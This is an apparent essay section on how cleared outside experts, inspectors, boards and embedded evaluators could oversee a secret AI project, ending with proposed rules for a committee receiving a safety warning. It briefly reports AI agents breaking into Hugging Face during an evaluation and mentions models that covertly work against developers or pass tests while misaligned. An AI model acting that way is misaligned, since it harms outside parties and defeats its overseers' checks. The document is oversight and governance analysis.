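JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who hold clearances and spend several weeks each summer on questions from government agencies. An agency pays for a study, gives the members access to the files and receives a report, which may stay classified. This arrangement relaxes the ban on consulting outsiders without disclosing anything to the public. The members choose their own successors and mostly have other jobs, so they risk little by reporting findings an agency dislikes.

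In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads age. Officials had been planning on lifetimes of 45 to 60 years, but JASON concluded that most types of core would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacements. In 1995 JASON had advised that the country could keep its weapons reliable without small nuclear tests, and within days Bill Clinton endorsed a ban on all such tests.

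JASON depends on agencies for its questions and its money. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency dropped it after the members refused to admit candidates the agency had picked, and in 2019 another Pentagon office declined to renew its contract. Other parts of the government took over its funding both times. Its members may also lack the right expertise for AI. In a 2017 report on AI, JASON wrote that artificial general intelligence attracted attention out of proportion to its success so far. That was defensible then, but a committee judging the memo would want people who work on current models.

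Congress can also appoint cleared experts itself. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. They could question the laboratories and the military. The committee published an unclassified version of their report that December.

The Drell panel reported that new three-dimensional computer simulations had shown a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than their designers had believed. It also worried about the Trident II submarine missile. The missile's W88 warheads used an explosive that a violent accident could set off, and they sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. A safer explosive existed, but it was heavier.

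The panel's results were mixed. The Air Force retired a bomber missile that safety engineers had long worried might explode in a fire. But Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had already taken it off alert in June 1990, soon after *The Washington Post* reported the danger and six months before the panel finished. The Navy kept the W88, which still uses the more sensitive explosive. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, had been warning about older bomber weapons since the 1970s, so the panel probably helped mainly by making insiders' concerns harder to dismiss, and the memo's author might need the same kind of help.

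### Appointed opponents and standing inspectors

The court that approves intelligence wiretaps usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 a law has required it to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for security clearances. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they decide it would be inappropriate. The adviser, whose job is to look for objections, can read the relevant classified material and argue for privacy or explain the technology.

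Advisers have changed some court decisions. In 2018, after hearing from them, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications were inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record why they were searching for an American. A higher court upheld part of his ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

The weak point is that judges decide which cases need an adviser. They approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Trump's campaign, without appointing one. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. An adviser might not have caught them either, because investigators found them only by comparing the applications with the FBI's files.

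Inspectors general can make such comparisons because the law gives them access to their agencies' records, so they can often see records from different compartments. They publish what they can. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate a substantial and specific danger to public safety, which might include a dangerous AI model. But she doubts that the office has the technical expertise, and suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

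An inspector's report usually comes months or years after the decision. The Secretary of Defense can also stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, although Congress must then be told.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that the program had no adequate legal basis. Congress ended the program the next year. But the board examined the program only after Edward Snowden had exposed it.

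In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving only the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members for a quorum. Her term was due to expire in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the board has had a quorum since. Even a full board would have authority over the memo only if the government was using the model against terrorism.

### A board that can refuse

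Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a single government-run AGI project safer, without saying whether the government should create one. She draws on interviews with specialists to propose a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to forbid the project from training or using a model. Most existing boards have less power. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the boards she bases hers on, has a right to enter the Energy Department's weapons sites, and the department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them.

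The board would vote at set points, such as before training begins, before anyone uses a finished model inside the project, and before the model gets access to new systems. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority would have to accept it. She doesn't say how large the supermajority would be, but if it were two thirds, seven of the ten members would have to agree, and the six-to-four vote in AI 2027's race ending would not be enough.

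That rule would not automatically cover the memo, because the ten members have presumably already approved the model and are deciding whether to keep using it. Unless the model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance, the committee would need another rule that a credible warning cancels the approval until the members renew it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require staff to report on a model at regular intervals, each time its effective computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever it showed a listed capability. Urgent reports would go to the board, the auditors and senior officials at once. Her precedent is a government system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt would require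 approval from increasingly senior people.

For slower disagreements, she borrows a process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection and the employee can appeal. In her version, someone else could present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous. The panel would have to resolve the objection, whereas many agencies' dissent channels only pass it upward.

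These rules mostly address how warnings are handled inside the project. They would do less for an expert outside it, since the board would be bound by the same secrecy as the staff. Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that few people have the right expertise and that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board under pressure to keep up with a rival might lower its standards rather than pause.

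### Outside evaluators in the companies' offices

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published its account on August 26, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs the same day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

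The public therefore had an outside account of a serious failure about six weeks after it happened, much faster than most inspectors general manage. But the reviewers had access because OpenAI granted it. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership and acknowledges that AI companies provide access for METR's work. It is less clear which records each group could read or what OpenAI could remove from their reports.

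Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works within a company, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. The argument still seems right, and it applies equally to the memo, since the ten members are using their model internally.

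On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

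The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Reviewers | What they can see | What they can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
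| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |

The first two rows come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has six people at Anthropic, with desks and company computers. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, which effectively makes the arrangement a compartment.

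Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason for the arrangement. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, and one obvious difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner.

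Redaction can hide much of the evidence behind a published review. On November 5, METR published the results of a separate review that had begun before the embedded team's work. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could help others go faster.

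METR could still disagree with the company in public. Anthropic's risk report covered the models the company had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check who is right, but they now know what to ask about.

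OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the company's researchers.

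These terms seem to fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group. Von Arx objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

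*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's conditions, under which Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of evaluators but thinks the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

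Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Neither company is known to have given its evaluators the power to stop a model. The evaluators' access also depends on the work being a trade secret rather than classified. If officials classified it, evaluators without clearances would have to leave, and the company could no longer decide alone what they may publish.

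### Publishing everything but the weights

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests letting at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model that a company still uses internally. They would send questions over a monitored connection and never receive the weights. The company would publish its models' scores once they passed a set level, and keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment. Its employees could criticize the safety case on social media without asking permission.

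This would relax almost every restriction on the committee. A university researcher could test the model instead of waiting to be given access to the secret work. The same small group would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo concedes, but it would hear from many more people. He thinks a published safety case would do little to speed up a rival, and that project leaders will exaggerate the security risk.

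AI 2040: Plan A, which Kokotajlo's group published in 2026, makes openness part of an international agreement to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo said in Axios' *First look* that he wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The plan separates data centers that train models from those that run approved models for customers. Outsiders could inspect the research in the training centers, while the centers serving customers would release only verified answers, so that nobody could copy the weights. Publishing the research is also meant to weaken the incentive to race, since competitors could read about each discovery. The company that made the discovery might still profit from moving first.

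No frontier company has worked this way. Kokotajlo offers Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

The most serious security objection is that protecting the weights of today's best model doesn't help much if published training methods let others train an equally dangerous one or improve a model whose weights are already public. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the lowest rate and about 28 at the highest. He rates such progress as almost impossible to reverse and would restrict research that increases general capabilities.

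Barnett is writing about governments' ability to restrain AI, not about Plan A. Both plans involve international monitoring, but they treat new methods very differently. Publishing new methods is much easier to defend if governments can already find and monitor nearly all the powerful chips. Publishing safety cases and test results is less of a problem, so a government could do that, as Kokotajlo proposes, without publishing how to train the model.

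Ten thousand users would also include some with bad intentions. If one in a thousand worked for a foreign intelligence service, that service would have ten people questioning the model. Monitoring might catch an attempt to plan a cyberattack, but it would be less likely to catch a spy who asked the same questions as an honest safety researcher.

### A workable package for the ten members

The committee could use parts of these designs without publishing its methods or sharing its weights. It would have to adopt the rules well before the memo arrived. The committee's existence and remit should be public.

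The committee should begin by getting about a dozen outside specialists cleared, starting roughly a year ahead. If each had an even chance of being available and free of conflicts on a given day, the chance of finding at least three would be 98 percent with a list of twelve, but only 66 percent with a list of six. Someone other than the committee's chair, perhaps the National Academy of Sciences, should propose the names. The specialists should serve fixed terms, and officials should have to give written reasons for removing one, because a person taken off an access list doesn't get the usual right of appeal.

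One committee member should be able to read every compartment. She shouldn't run any part of the project, and she should have two cleared engineers to help her compare the underlying records and check, for example, whether three alarming results came from the same faulty software. Her access would make her a valuable target for a spy, but without it the committee might vote on three summaries that nobody had compared. To reduce the risk, she should read the files on secure premises and take no copies away.

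Any member should have the right to call a listed specialist without asking the chair. Officials could decide in advance that these specialists need to know about warnings concerning a model's safety. Officials could still withhold details of a military use, but would have to tell the whole committee in writing what kind of information they had withheld. Only the specialists a member called would read the memo, which would keep the added risk of a leak small.

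Members' remarks should stay private for some years so that they speak more freely, but any member who votes against the majority should be able to record her reasons. Her dissent should go within a day to the President, an inspector general and the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings. The rules should forbid using it against her in a clearance review, as the government used Oppenheimer's against him, and a statute would protect her better than an executive order.

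Disclosure should happen automatically unless officials act to stop it. After 30 days, the committee could publish how many serious warnings it had considered and how it had voted. After a year, it could release each warning without the technical details that would help an attacker, and after five years it could release the transcript. Officials could postpone a release only if they announced the postponement. Whoever classifies the memo could set dates for its parts at the start, since Executive Order 13526 already requires the classifier to set a date or event for declassification.

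If the memo arrived on a Monday morning, the committee could restrict the model to essential tasks and call three specialists that day. On Tuesday the specialists could question the model on the company's machines while the member with full access compared the logs. On Wednesday each specialist could give the committee a page of conclusions, and the members could vote. Three days wouldn't be enough to establish that the model was safe, but the committee might find out that a reassuring test was worthless.

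The package would still have many gaps. Many foreign researchers couldn't join the list, although the committee could send them a description of the test without naming the model. A specialist might share the company's blind spots, and a misaligned model might behave well in her tests too. Someone who had never heard of the problem could have the result the committee needed. Nine members could hear all the evidence and still outvote the tenth, and a president could dissolve the committee or ignore it. The rules also depend on someone writing the memo, and a researcher who expected to lose her clearance for writing it might wait for better evidence.
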